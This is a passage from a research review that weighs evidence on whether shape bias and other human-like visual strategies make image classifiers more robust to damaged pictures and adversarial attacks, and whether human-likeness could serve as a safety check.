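Mummadi and colleagues ranked the networks by their number of shape answers, which puts the network trained on edge maps ahead of the one trained on stylised photographs. The usual ratio reverses that order, because the stylised network almost never named the texture. The ratio doesn't support the shape hypothesis either, although the network with the highest ratio was also one of the most robust. Training on edge maps raised the ratio from 22% to 75% with no benefit, and the blended network was 17 points more accurate on damaged pictures than the edge-map network despite having a lower ratio.

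The pattern held for three other architectures. In a ResNet-50, for example, edge maps raised the number of shape answers from 65 to 164 out of 400, while accuracy on damaged pictures fell from 58% to 52%. With 200 classes instead of 20, training on edge maps and then stylised photographs again produced more shape answers and less robustness than training on stylised photographs alone.

Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation works as a strong form of augmentation and that the higher shape bias is a by-product. Stylisation shows the network the same object with many different surfaces, in pictures that still resemble photographs. Borrowing styles from other photographs in the same collection worked nearly as well as using paintings. This account fits a 2021 comparison of 52 models, in which Geirhos and colleagues found that self-supervised SimCLR networks coped unusually well with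 noise and low contrast. Networks trained on labels with the same augmentations did just as well, so the augmentations explained the gain.

One objection is that edge maps may teach a network to detect local pieces of contour rather than whole objects, and noise or frost adds false contours. A better grasp of whole objects might still help. Mummadi and colleagues have some evidence that edge maps teach more than local contours. When they cut pictures into 16 pieces and shuffled them, the standard network still recognised 67%, but the edge-map network recognised only 28%, which suggests that the edge-map network depended more on how the parts fit together. However, a network trained on edges may be especially sensitive to the seams that shuffling creates. None of these studies compared robustness with a stricter test of whole shape, such as the visual anagrams.

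A last experiment suggests that robustness depends partly on which features a network uses. The researchers froze all the filters of a standard network, then used pictures with one kind of damage to adjust only the numbers that rescale and shift the filters' responses. Accuracy rose from 43% to 77% on blurred pictures and from 67% to 81% on frosted ones. The same adjustment on stylised pictures doubled the number of shape answers. The method requires knowing the damage in advance, so it isn't a practical remedy. But it shows that ordinary training already produces features that survive damage and the network gives them too little weight, much as Hermann and colleagues found for shape.

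### One architecture, 48 ways of training

Mummadi and colleagues tested one form of robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, looked for a broader connection across 48 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet without extra data. Fifteen were trained adversarially (one with an attack size of zero, as a control), twelve with various kinds of augmentation, ten with modern training recipes, six with self-supervision and three on stylised images. The other two were the standard network and one with frozen random filters.

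Keeping the architecture fixed matters because architecture can affect both shape bias and robustness. Vision transformers usually have a higher shape bias than CNNs and also do better on altered images. In a mix of the two, shape bias would correlate with robustness even if it had no effect on robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper found that many correlations from earlier studies disappeared once every network had the same architecture.

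They tested the networks on four groups of pictures. One contained ordinary photographs similar to the training set. Another contained damaged pictures and photographs that most ImageNet models get wrong. A third contained sketches, cartoons, toys and stylised pictures, and the last contained adversarial attacks. These six networks show how poorly shape bias tracks the results:

| ResNet-50 training | Shape bias | Ordinary photographs | Damaged pictures | Sketches | Under attack |
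|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21% | 76% | 41% | 24% | 18% |
| Modern recipe | 17% | 80% | 50% | 28% | 40% |
| Two strong augmentations combined | 52% | 76% | 60% | 33% | 40% |
| Stylised pictures only | 81% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| Adversarial, moderate | 45% | 72% | 39% | 25% | 66% |
| Adversarial, strong | 72% | 55% | 29% | 19% | 53% |

The network trained only on stylised pictures had the highest shape bias of all 48 and the lowest accuracy under attack. The network trained with the modern recipe had one of the lowest shape biases, yet it beat the standard network on every test in the table.

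On ordinary photographs, shape bias clearly fell as accuracy rose. On other images, the relationship depended on the type of training. Among adversarially trained networks, performance first rose with shape bias and then fell. Among the other networks, shape bias correlated only with accuracy on images such as sketches and cartoons, and only moderately. This makes sense, because sketches have little of the texture the networks learned from photographs.

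Gavrikov and Keuper also tested two other differences between people and networks. The first is that people recognise objects mainly through a narrow band of spatial frequencies, a limited range between coarse and fine detail, so noise outside that band hardly affects them. Networks use a wider band, and those with a narrower, more human-like one did better on ordinary and damaged pictures but worse under attack. The second is that some networks can classify a few photographs filtered to leave only very fine detail, in which people see little more than noise. These networks generally did better on everything except attacks. Better generalisation on some tests therefore went with both a human-like trait and a trait that people lack.

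Ordinary accuracy was a much better predictor. Its rank correlation with the other tests averaged 0.79, excluding stylised pictures and attacks. A human-likeness score would be useful only if it improved on predictions made from accuracy alone. It might do so among networks with nearly equal accuracy, since D'Amour and colleagues' fifty copies of one network differed on pixelated pictures in ways their ordinary accuracy didn't predict.

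The fixed design also limits the conclusion. Both the ResNet-50 and its training set of 1.3 million photographs are small by current standards, so the study leaves out the large transformers and caption-trained models that come closest to people on cue-conflict images. It also can't test a preference for shape that comes from the architecture, for example from RepLKNet's wide filters. The researchers found similar results in a few mid-sized vision transformers, but these were also trained only on ImageNet.

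Keeping the architecture fixed doesn't isolate the effect of shape bias either, because each training method changes many things at once. Strong adversarial training raises shape bias but lowers ordinary accuracy, which could hide a small benefit from preferring shape. For the network trained with two combined augmentations, Mummadi and colleagues' results suggest that the augmentation itself, rather than shape bias, explains the better generalisation.

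Many researchers still assume the link exists. *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites it as established, and reports that an early training stage based on object shape raised both shape bias and accuracy on the 17 altered image sets in the model-vs-human collection. This result has the same weakness as the original 2018 result, because the extra training could have improved shape bias and accuracy separately.

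### Judging similarity as people do

Better evidence for human-likeness comes from a measure that doesn't involve texture. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) compared 491 image models with more than 425,000 human judgments of how similar two pictures are. For each model, they calculated the distances between the same pictures in its internal representation. One of their measures of alignment is how often these distances match people's judgments about whether a picture is more like picture A or picture B.

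They had a theoretical reason to expect a benefit. Imagine a teacher who describes a new object to a student using only answers to such questions. If the two disagree on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions, the information the student gets from each answer is

$$C = 1+\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

If the student and teacher never disagree, each answer gives the student one bit of information. If they disagree on 10% of questions, each answer gives 0.53 bits, so the student needs nearly twice as many. At 50%, the answers give no information. At 90%, they give 0.53 bits again, because a student who knows that the teacher's answers are usually reversed can flip them. The theory therefore predicts a U-shape, in which models with very high or very low alignment learn a new category from fewer examples than those in between.

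The data had roughly that shape. When the researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' features, using between one and 80 examples of each new category, the five most aligned models did best. Alignment accounted for about 20% of the variance in learning from a single example. The most aligned models also did best on unfamiliar pictures, and the least aligned came second:

| Models, by alignment with human similarity judgments | Photographs that fool most ImageNet models | Cartoons, toys and other renditions | Sketches |
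|---|---|---|---|
| Five highest | 60% | 62% | 48% |
| Five nearest the average | 10% | 39% | 27% |
| Five lowest | 31% | 51% | 38% |

These differences are large, but the groups also differ in ordinary accuracy. After correcting for ImageNet accuracy, Sucholutsky and Griffiths report correlations between 0.11 and 0.24, so alignment explains at most about a further 6% of the variance in robustness. These correlations also use the squared distance from average alignment, which is the same for a model far below the average as for one equally far above it. The researchers say that alignment itself also correlated positively and significantly with each outcome, and they conclude that high alignment may be sufficient for robustness but isn't necessary.

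Even the modest remaining link may have another cause. Models first trained on a larger version of ImageNet tended to have both higher alignment and better few-shot learning, and correcting for ImageNet accuracy doesn't remove every benefit of the extra data. The left side of the U is also doubtful support for the theory, which puts the low point at 50% agreement, whereas the analysis put it at the average of the 491 models. BEiT, a family of transformers, combined very low alignment with excellent few-shot learning, and such families could produce the left side without anything like a student reversing a teacher's answers.

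The link also weakened as the new pictures became less like those used to measure alignment, which limits its use as a safety signal. The link was strongest for photographs of objects, weaker for greyscale pictures of clothing and weakest for handwritten digits.

### Training against attacks

Everything so far concerns pictures that are hard by accident. An adversarial attack makes them hard on purpose, by searching for the small change $\delta$ that raises the model's loss the most:

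$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \ell(f(X+\delta),Y)$$

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change small, usually too small for people to notice. People aren't fooled by such pictures, so resistance to attacks might be part of seeing as people do. Adversarial training raises shape bias, which seems to confirm this.

The 2021 comparison included five ResNet-50s trained with adversarial attacks of increasing size. Shape bias rose with each increase, and the network trained with the largest attacks had a stronger shape bias than nearly all the other models. But Geirhos and colleagues found that the same networks became more vulnerable to random distortions. Rotating an image by 90 degrees led to a 50% drop in accuracy.

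Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements for networks with the same five attack sizes show how these effects fit together. Here $\epsilon$ limits the total change over the whole picture:

| Attack size in training | Shape bias | Ordinary photographs | Damaged pictures | Under a small attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 76% | 41% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 73% | 41% | 64% |
| 1 | 48% | 70% | 39% | 64% |
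| 3 | 65% | 63% | 35% | 59% |
| 5 | 69% | 56% | 31% | 54% |

Shape bias more than triples, while accuracy falls by a quarter on damaged pictures and by about the same proportion on ordinary photographs. Each network keeps between 54% and 56% of its ordinary accuracy when pictures are damaged, so on this set the large increase in shape bias made the networks neither more nor less sensitive to damage overall. The average may hide opposite effects, since adversarially trained networks are known to do badly on low-contrast pictures.

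The last column needs a similar correction. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that a balance of shape and texture works best against attacks, because accuracy peaks at a shape bias near one half. But their test attack was so small that it barely reduced the accuracy of the most strongly trained networks. Those networks scored lower mainly because they were worse at recognising objects even without an attack. Accuracy under attack rises from 25% of ordinary accuracy in the first row to 96% in the last. A larger test attack might well favour the networks with the highest shape bias.

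Within this series, shape bias correlates with resistance to attack. This is probably because attacks on ImageNet pictures mostly alter fine detail, so adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail, which includes most texture. The network trained only on stylised pictures came to prefer shape without adversarial training, and its accuracy under attack was 12%.

It is also unclear how human-like adversarially trained networks are. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* reports that adversarial training barely shifted the preference between shape and texture when the two appeared in separate pictures. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that an adversarially trained network scored well below the human range even on the usual cue-conflict test.

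### Does alignment predict resistance to attack?

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested 118 models from the Brain-Score collection to see whether the link extends beyond one family of networks. Each model already had scores on 106 benchmarks, which covered neural alignment, behavioural alignment and "engineering" tasks such as recognising distorted pictures.

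The researchers attacked every model with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four methods. They kept the attacks unusually small so that accuracy would differ between models instead of falling to zero for all of them. The largest attack changed each colour value by at most one step on a scale from 0 to 255.

Average neural alignment explained at most 13% of the variance in accuracy under attack, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.36. Average behavioural alignment explained 7.1%, and only for the weakest attack. Engineering scores explained up to 27% for the two weaker attacks. On this evidence, a model's performance on other tasks predicts its resistance to small attacks better than its neural alignment does.

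The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. Scores on many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness under the two stronger attacks, but the cue-conflict benchmarks had some of the strongest positive correlations. These benchmarks give a higher score to models that name the shape, so models with more shape answers tended to be more robust. Hoak and colleagues describe them as measuring selectivity or preference for texture, which could wrongly suggest that texture-biased models are harder to attack. Two neural benchmarks also stood out. They measure how well a model predicts the responses of early visual areas to pictures of textures, so a high score doesn't mean that the model recognises objects by texture.

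Adversarially trained models could account for much of the shape correlation. About a dozen of the 118 models have names that indicate training on adversarial images, and such models tend to score high on both shape bias and robustness. If twelve models averaged three standard deviations higher than the other 106 on both measures, the correlation over all 118 would be about 0.45, even if shape bias and robustness were unrelated within each group.

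Hoak and colleagues don't report the correlation without these models, though recomputing it would be simple. Among Gavrikov and Keuper's networks without adversarial training, shape bias had no significant correlation with accuracy under attack. If the same is true of the Brain-Score models, a high shape bias mostly indicates that a model was trained on attacks, which its developers already know.

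The study also casts doubt on an earlier argument that brain-like models are more secure. Hoak and colleagues had to exclude seven networks whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack could not run on them. That stage alters or hides the gradients, which an attacker uses to work out which way to change each pixel. Earlier reports may therefore have overestimated how well such networks resist attacks, since an attack without usable gradients can fail on a network that a better attack would easily fool.

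### Pictures on which robust models disagree

The converse question is whether models that resist attacks also classify pictures as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with pictures designed to divide robust models. They took four adversarially trained networks, two CNNs and two transformers, and assigned each pair two different categories, such as lion and golden retriever. A search program then adjusted the input to an image generator to make this quantity as small as possible:

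$$L = -\log f_1(A\mid x)-\log f_2(B\mid x)$$

Here $f_1(A\mid x)$ is the probability the first network gives to category $A$ for picture $x$, and $f_2(B\mid x)$ is the probability the second gives to category $B$. The quantity approaches zero only if each network is confident in its own category. The generator had been trained on photographs, so the resulting pictures contained object-like forms instead of the meaningless patterns such searches often produce.

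The final set had 1,008 pictures. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two categories without a time limit, so each picture had ten human answers. People mostly agreed. An individual's choice matched the majority of the other nine viewers about 86% of the time.

On the pictures made to divide them, the four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average would have been 50% whatever people chose, because each comparison was between two networks that disagreed, so every human answer matched exactly one of them. The narrow range shows that no network matched people clearly better than the others. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's preferences, that network scored about 86% on its own pictures and the others scored lower, but no network came close to 86% with real people's choices.

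Results from 17 other robust models are more informative because those models played no part in making the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% between two people and 50% for guessing. The best of the 17 reached 73.2%. The models agreed with one another about as often as they agreed with people (67.2%), so they don't seem to share an alternative way of drawing the boundaries between these categories.

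The 14-point gap probably overstates the difference on ordinary pictures. The search was for pictures that robust networks disagree on, and several of the 17 networks have designs similar to the four used in the search. Nobody searched for pictures that people disagree on, which might also exist. But unclear pictures don't fully explain the gap, because for the original four networks, agreement stayed near 50% even on pictures that all ten viewers classified the same way.

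Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between a model's agreement with people and its size, ordinary accuracy or accuracy under attack. With only 17 models, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. All 17 were also robust, scoring between 42% and 64% under a strong attack, so comparing them reveals little about how robust networks differ from ordinary ones. Reznik and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with small pictures that compared a robust network with an ordinary one, in which people usually sided with the robust network.

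Adversarial training may therefore bring a network somewhat closer to people without making its categories match theirs. Its objective only requires the network to keep the same answer when a training photograph changes slightly. It does not directly cover images that differ more, such as one halfway between a lion and a retriever, and robust networks and people often disagree about those.

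## What happens when models are trained to be human-like?

To test whether a human-like strategy makes a model robust, researchers have trained models to be more human-like and looked at what else changes. This is more direct than comparing finished models, which can't show whether the strategy is the cause because robust models differ from the rest in many other ways. The training has drawn on the regions people mark in pictures, the way infants' eyesight matures, and people's judgements of which objects are alike.

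### When the score becomes a target

Training a model to be human-like can make its human-likeness score less trustworthy. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. If a government ranks schools by exam results, a school can teach the subject better or drill its pupils on past papers. The results improve either way, so they no longer show how well the pupils understand the subject.

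Training can raise a human-likeness score by changing the information the model uses to recognise objects, in which case the higher score is accurate, or by changing only what the test happens to detect. Training on Stylized-ImageNet came close to the second case, since it nearly quadrupled a ResNet-50's shape bias but barely changed Doshi and colleagues' index of whole-shape representation. Fine-tuning raised shape bias in Tuli and colleagues' ResNet but made its errors less like people's. Changing the prompt can also shift the score without any training.

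One way to tell the two cases apart is to check measures that the model was not trained to improve. If the model really uses different information, some of these should change too. A measure that nearly duplicates the target will rise with it in either case. If a measure is too different from the target, it may not change even when the strategy has, since the various kinds of human-likeness are only weakly related. The most informative measure tests the same property by different means. The comparison also needs a control model trained in the same way but without the part meant to make it human-like, because longer training or better data can improve many scores at once.

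### Training on the regions people mark

An ordinary classifier pays no penalty for recognising a monkey by the branch it sits on. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, introduced such a penalty, which they call the neural harmonizer. It uses the maps of diagnostic regions that ClickMe players drew. For each training picture with a map, the program takes four steps:

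1. It computes the network's own attribution map, meaning its sensitivity to each pixel.
2. It blurs and shrinks both maps to several sizes, so that rough agreement about location counts as well as exact agreement.
3. It rescales each map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then sets every below-average value to 0.
4. It adds the difference between the maps to the usual classification loss.

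Write $g$ for the network's map, $h$ for the human one, $P_i$ for the $i$-th size, and $z(\cdot)^+$ for the rescaling and cutting. The full loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(f(X),Y) + \lambda_1\sum_i\left\lVert z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(h))^+\right\rVert_2 + \lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

where $\lambda_1$ sets how much the human maps count and the last term keeps the parameters $\theta_j$ small. Suppose a picture has four regions, and the network's sensitivities to them are 1, 1, 2 and 8. Step 3 turns these into 0, 0, 0 and 1.7. Sensitivities ten times as large would give the same result, so the network can't lower the penalty by scaling its whole map up or down. It has to change where it is sensitive. Fewer than 200,000 of ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures have maps, and the rest contribute only the classification loss.

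On pictures held out from training, a vision transformer's agreement with the human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, where 100% is the agreement between two halves of the players. A preference for the centre could explain some of this agreement, but not all of it. People tend to mark the middle of a picture, and one average map, used for every picture, matched individual maps better than half of the 84 ordinary networks did. But the best ordinary network reached only 38%.

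Harmonising the models didn't reduce their accuracy. The harmonised transformer was 4% more accurate than the ordinary one, and VGG16 and ResNet-50 also improved. As a control, Fel and colleagues trained VGG16 and ResNet-50 with the same recipe but without the human maps, and these networks only matched their published accuracy. They didn't run this control on the transformer, so its training recipe may account for part of its gain.

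The networks were trained to match the maps, so matching them can't show that their strategy changed. In a separate experiment that tested the networks' decisions, the researchers hid most of each picture behind noise and revealed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that people consider important, starting with the most important. They gave 199 people 550 milliseconds to say whether each picture showed an animal. As more pixels appeared, the harmonised transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, while an ordinary transformer used the same pixels less efficiently. The training didn't require this, and there would be no reason for a superficial change in a network's map to make it better at recognising animals from those pixels, so this is fairly good evidence that the strategy changed.

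The brain results are harder to interpret. In the 2023 study by Linsley and colleagues, harmonised networks best predicted neural activity in the inferior temporal cortex, but the recorded neurons came from face-selective regions, and ClickMe players tend to mark the faces of animals. A network trained to rely on faces might predict these neurons better without becoming more brain-like in general. Repeating the comparison on Brain-Score's pictures of cars, fruits and other objects would help settle this.

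### Harder to fool, or just easier to predict?

In *Adversarial Alignment* (2023), Linsley, Feng and colleagues tested the harmonizer against attacks. For each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they searched for the smallest change that altered a network's answer, then measured how large the change was and how well its location matched the human map.

Among the ordinary networks in the study, more accurate ones required larger image changes to fool them (a rank correlation of 0.70). An EVA model with 89.6% accuracy was about as hard to fool as adversarially trained ResNet-50s. Yet attacks on more accurate networks matched the human maps less well (a correlation of −0.53), and for that EVA model the match was worse than chance. Networks can therefore become harder to attack while the features that attacks exploit become less human-like.

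Fooling a harmonised ResNet-50 took an average change of 14.7, compared with 24.0 for an adversarially trained one, but the harmonised network was 14% more accurate on ordinary pictures. Attacks on harmonised networks concentrated on the parts of a picture that people mark. One attack distorted a monkey's face and left the rest of the picture alone. Linsley and colleagues argue that such attacks are less dangerous, because people would either notice them or also find the object harder to recognise.

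The location of the attacks is weak evidence of a changed strategy, because an attack follows the network's sensitivity to each pixel, and the harmonizer trains that sensitivity to match the human maps. The size of the attack's change to the image is a better test, but this attack took only three steps, so misleading sensitivities could make a network look more robust than it is. Hoak and colleagues excluded several networks because their sensitivities were misleading.

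The study's own networks allow a stricter test because they include four versions of MaxViT, a transformer, that differ in how much weight the human maps carried in training. Increasing that weight tenfold raised agreement with the maps from 45% to 59% and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. If resistance to a stronger attack rose in step with agreement across versions like these, that would be much better evidence that one causes the other.

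### Imitating a child's eyesight

Infants see a blurry, washed-out world, and their vision takes years to mature. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated this by degrading a network's training pictures according to a simulated age, from birth to 25 years. They used an ordinary classification loss and made the training human-like through the degradation schedule, which they fitted to decades of eyesight measurements.

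The first part of the schedule is blur. For a picture $w$ pixels wide, its strength is

$$\sigma = \frac{4\,(20/600)\,w}{100\,x}$$

where $x$ is visual acuity, about 20/600 for a newborn and 1 for an adult with normal sight. In a 224-pixel picture, the blur falls from about 9 pixels to 0.3.

The second part is contrast. The program breaks the picture down into waves of light and dark, from broad to fine, and deletes every wave whose power is below a threshold:

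$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(\lfloor t/\lambda\rfloor,1)}$$

Here $t$ is the age in months, $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest wave, and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity, which rises from near 0 to 1. $\beta$ sets the threshold at birth, and $\lambda$ affects how quickly it falls. With $\beta$ at 0.0001, a newborn network loses every wave with less than about a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power, and an adult network loses none. Finally, the program fades in colour by mixing a grey copy of the picture with the original.

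An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on EcoSet had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. A mild version of the schedule raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A stronger version raised shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and the strongest reached a shape bias of 90%. The schedule also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including transformers.

The loss does not reward shape, but shape bias was still a target because Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings on a smaller dataset and chose versions partly by their shape bias. The same settings then worked on EcoSet and ImageNet, so the result wasn't limited to one training set, but the cue-conflict test was the same throughout.

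Two controls help to explain the effect. In the first, the network saw the same levels of degradation in random order. Its shape bias was lower than with the natural order for most of training, so the sequence matters as well as the variety. The second varied which parts of vision started out immature:

| What matures during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 34% |
| Sharpness | 41% |
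| Sharpness and colour | 44% |
| Contrast | 73% |
| Sharpness, contrast and colour | 85% |

Earlier attempts focused on blur, but contrast matters far more here. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong, broad waves carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry mostly texture even when they are broad. Each row comes from a single training run, but the gap between 44% and 73% is much too wide to be explained by variation between runs.

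The best test of whether these networks use shape is a set of pictures in which the contents of a natural scene, such as a forest or a market, also form the outline of a cat or a guitar. The pictures were not used in training or to choose settings. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of them, one trained on stylised pictures in 14.3%, and one trained with the strongest developmental schedule in 36.2%. This suggests that the schedule changed the strategy, while stylised training mostly raised the shape-bias score. However, the mildest version of the schedule achieved most of the gain in shape bias, reaching about 70%, but named the hidden shape in only 16.4% of the pictures.

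The developmental network also beat GPT-4o (15.2%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (21.2%), but that comparison is less convincing. Lu and colleagues write that they prompted these models to spot the shape, but in the prompt they print, they ask only for the best of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a model that names the scene has followed the instruction.

The gains on damaged pictures were also real but uneven. At high severity, the network with the middle version of the schedule was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate when the image quality was poor. Blur is close to what the network was trained on, so the gains on rain and missing pixels, which are less similar to its training, are more impressive. But the shuffled control covered only shape bias, so the gains on damaged pictures could come from seeing many degraded pictures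 in any order, much as Mummadi and colleagues explained the benefit of stylisation.

Accuracy rose from 11% to 39% against the strongest of the main attack methods tested. But these attacks changed each colour value by at most a quarter of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, too small a change for an ordinary image file to record. Lu and colleagues compared the developmental network with adversarially trained networks, one of which had trained on changes 16 times as large. Those networks held up well against this kind of attack. The developmental network did better under random noise, with about twice their accuracy in one case. This evidence suggests that the schedule helps more with accidental damage than with deliberate attacks.

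### Copying people's sense of similarity

A classifier can tell a lizard from a lemon and still represent them as similar because both are yellow and bumpy. One ImageNet-trained transformer represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tried to correct this using human judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out. The judgements came from THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million answers about pictures of 1,854 objects.

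Models trained directly on those answers overfitted the few available pictures, and most became worse than before at learning ImageNet classes from a single example. They even agreed with people less on new THINGS judgements than models trained indirectly did.

That route, called AligNet, starts with a teacher model, a version of the vision-language model SigLIP. The researchers kept its network fixed and learned a linear transformation of its features that best reproduced people's choices, including how divided people were. This raised the teacher's agreement with people from 44% to 62%, close to the 67% maximum that noise in human answers allows. They then used the teacher to judge 10 million sets of three ImageNet pictures, each with two pictures from one cluster of similar pictures and a third from another cluster.

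For pictures $i$, $j$ and $k$, a model's probability that $i$ and $j$ belong together is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}+e^{S_{ik}/\tau}+e^{S_{jk}/\tau}}$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of their internal representations and $\tau$ controls how decisive the model is. With $\tau = 1$ and similarities of 3, 1 and 1, the first pair gets a probability of 79%. The student model learns to match the teacher's three probabilities, and a penalty stops its parameters from drifting far from where they started.

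The control is unusually good. The researchers ran the same procedure with a teacher that had never learned from human judgements. Agreement with people's odd-one-out choices, where guessing gives 33%, shows what the human data added:

| Student | Before | Teacher without human data | Teacher with human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels | 35% | 47% | 60% |
| DINOv2 | 51% | 49% | 62% |
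| SigLIP (smaller version) | 43% | 46% | 63% |

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested the aligned student beyond the odd-one-out choices it was trained to match. THINGS has one picture per object, so it contains no judgements about two pictures of the same kind of thing. The researchers chose 200 such pairs on which the student and its control disagreed most, and asked 49 people to rate how similar the content was. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the aligned model's similarities and −0.12 with the control's, which seemed to depend more on colour and style. The gap would be smaller on pairs not selected for disagreement. Even so, this is the clearest case among the three interventions of human data changing what a model responds to, and not only its score.

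Fine-tuning models to be more human-like improved generalisation more on some tests than on others. Fine-tuned models did better than the originals in 32 of 40 tests of learning from one example per class. They also did better when the training and test images for a class showed different subtypes, such as different breeds of dog. On photographs that fool most ImageNet models, accuracy rose by 5.6 points on average. Average accuracy rose by less than two points on damaged pictures and on renditions such as sketches, and the SigLIP models got slightly worse on both.

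Most of the improvement in one-example learning didn't come from the human data, since students of the control teacher gained nearly as much, presumably because SigLIP had learned from far more pictures than many of its students had. The human data helped a little more, improving results in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset. The tests with new breeds also resemble the training, which taught models to group pictures into broad categories. After training only on AligNet, a network with random starting weights did about as well as the others on some of these tests. However, the teacher's own network also improved on these tests when the researchers fine-tuned it on AligNet, which favours the human data because that network had no stronger model to copy.

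### Exchanging the tests

Each group mostly tested its models on tasks close to its own training target, and the groups could learn more by using each other's tests. Testing harmonised networks on cue-conflict images and hidden shapes would show whether they have learned to use outlines or only to look in the right place. Comparing the developmental networks with ClickMe maps would show whether they rely on the same parts of an image as people do. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not test AligNet models on cue-conflict images or deliberate attacks. Researchers could also run the error-consistency test on all three kinds of model.

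A network that improved on several of these would be good evidence for a general human-like strategy. If it improved only on the one it was trained on, the result would be harder to interpret. Training might have raised the score without making the network's strategy more human-like, or it might have made the network human-like in that one respect only.

### How large were the models?

None of these studies trained a model near the size of today's leading systems. The harmonised networks learned from ImageNet alone, and Fel and colleagues say that training a model like CLIP this way was too expensive and might need more human maps. The developmental networks saw at most 1.5 million pictures. Developers also have to apply the developmental method from the start of training, so they can't easily add it to a finished model.

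AligNet is easier to apply at scale because it fine-tunes existing models. The largest model Muttenthaler and colleagues tuned was the SigLIP teacher, which has roughly 400 million parameters, while ViT-22B has more than 50 times as many. Some vision-language models use SigLIP as their image network, so a developer could in principle swap in an aligned version. However, the study tested only the image networks, not full vision-language models.

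Larger systems may need less of this fine-tuning. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the majority of people on 61% of odd-one-out questions about very different objects. A typical person agreed with the majority of the others on 62%, and the aligned models did so on 66–69%.

It is unclear whether the benefit for generalisation grows or shrinks with scale. Among transformers trained on ImageNet, AligNet improved learning from ten examples per class by 2.4 points for a model with 22 million parameters, 6.3 for one with 87 million and 8.3 for one with 305 million. But SigLIP2, which is newer and stronger than SigLIP, gained less from AligNet, and on altered versions of ImageNet the effect was negligible or harmful.

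## Could human-likeness serve as a safety check?

A human-like strategy could make a model safer in two ways. The model might fail less often on unfamiliar pictures, though the evidence for that is weak. Or it might fail just as often, but under conditions that people can predict, so they could avoid using it there.

### The argument from foreseeable failure

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

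1. A model that recognises objects from the information people use will fail when that information is missing or misleading.
2. People fail under the same conditions.
3. People know roughly what those conditions are, such as fog, darkness or an odd viewing angle.
4. A human-likeness score shows, before deployment, whether a model uses that information.
5. So a high score tells people that they can foresee where the model will fail, and judge where to trust it.

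In their 2026 study of errors at different levels of difficulty, Xu and colleagues write that a model with human-like errors is more predictable in deployment, and that people will find its failures more acceptable. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) likewise predicts that more human-like models will resolve problems of predictability and interpretability. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024), Xu, Bikakis and colleagues imagine two equally accurate models, one that mistakes bears for cats and one that mistakes bears for books. They hold that models closer to people are "inherently more trustworthy".

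Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, explain why predictability is useful, though they are writing about language models. Existing safeguards, such as rotating casino dealers and counting instruments after surgery, are suited to human mistakes, which cluster around gaps in knowledge or periods of fatigue. Schneier and Sanders find that language models' mistakes are more scattered and are stated as confidently as correct answers. If AI systems made more human-like mistakes, existing safeguards would catch more of them.

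*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) cites two fatal accidents as examples of non-human errors. A Tesla failed to recognise a white truck against a cloudy sky, and an Uber car failed to recognise a woman crossing at night with a bicycle. But people also struggle to see in these conditions, so it isn't obvious that more human-like vision would have helped.

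How foreseeable would a human-like model's failures be? Suppose a person and a model each get 80% of pictures right. On Klein and colleagues' interpretation, error consistency (kappa) is then the share of answers that the model in effect copies from the person. That gives these figures:

| Kappa | Model errs where the person errs | Model errs where the person is right | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|
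| 0 | 20% | 20% | 4% of all pictures |
| 0.3 | 44% | 14% | 8.8% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 10% | 12% |

Two people agree on silhouettes with a kappa of about 0.5. Even when a model agrees with a person that closely, 40% of the model's mistakes are on pictures the person gets right, so the pictures one person gets wrong are only a rough guide to the ones the model gets wrong. Pooling many people's answers might predict the model's mistakes better.

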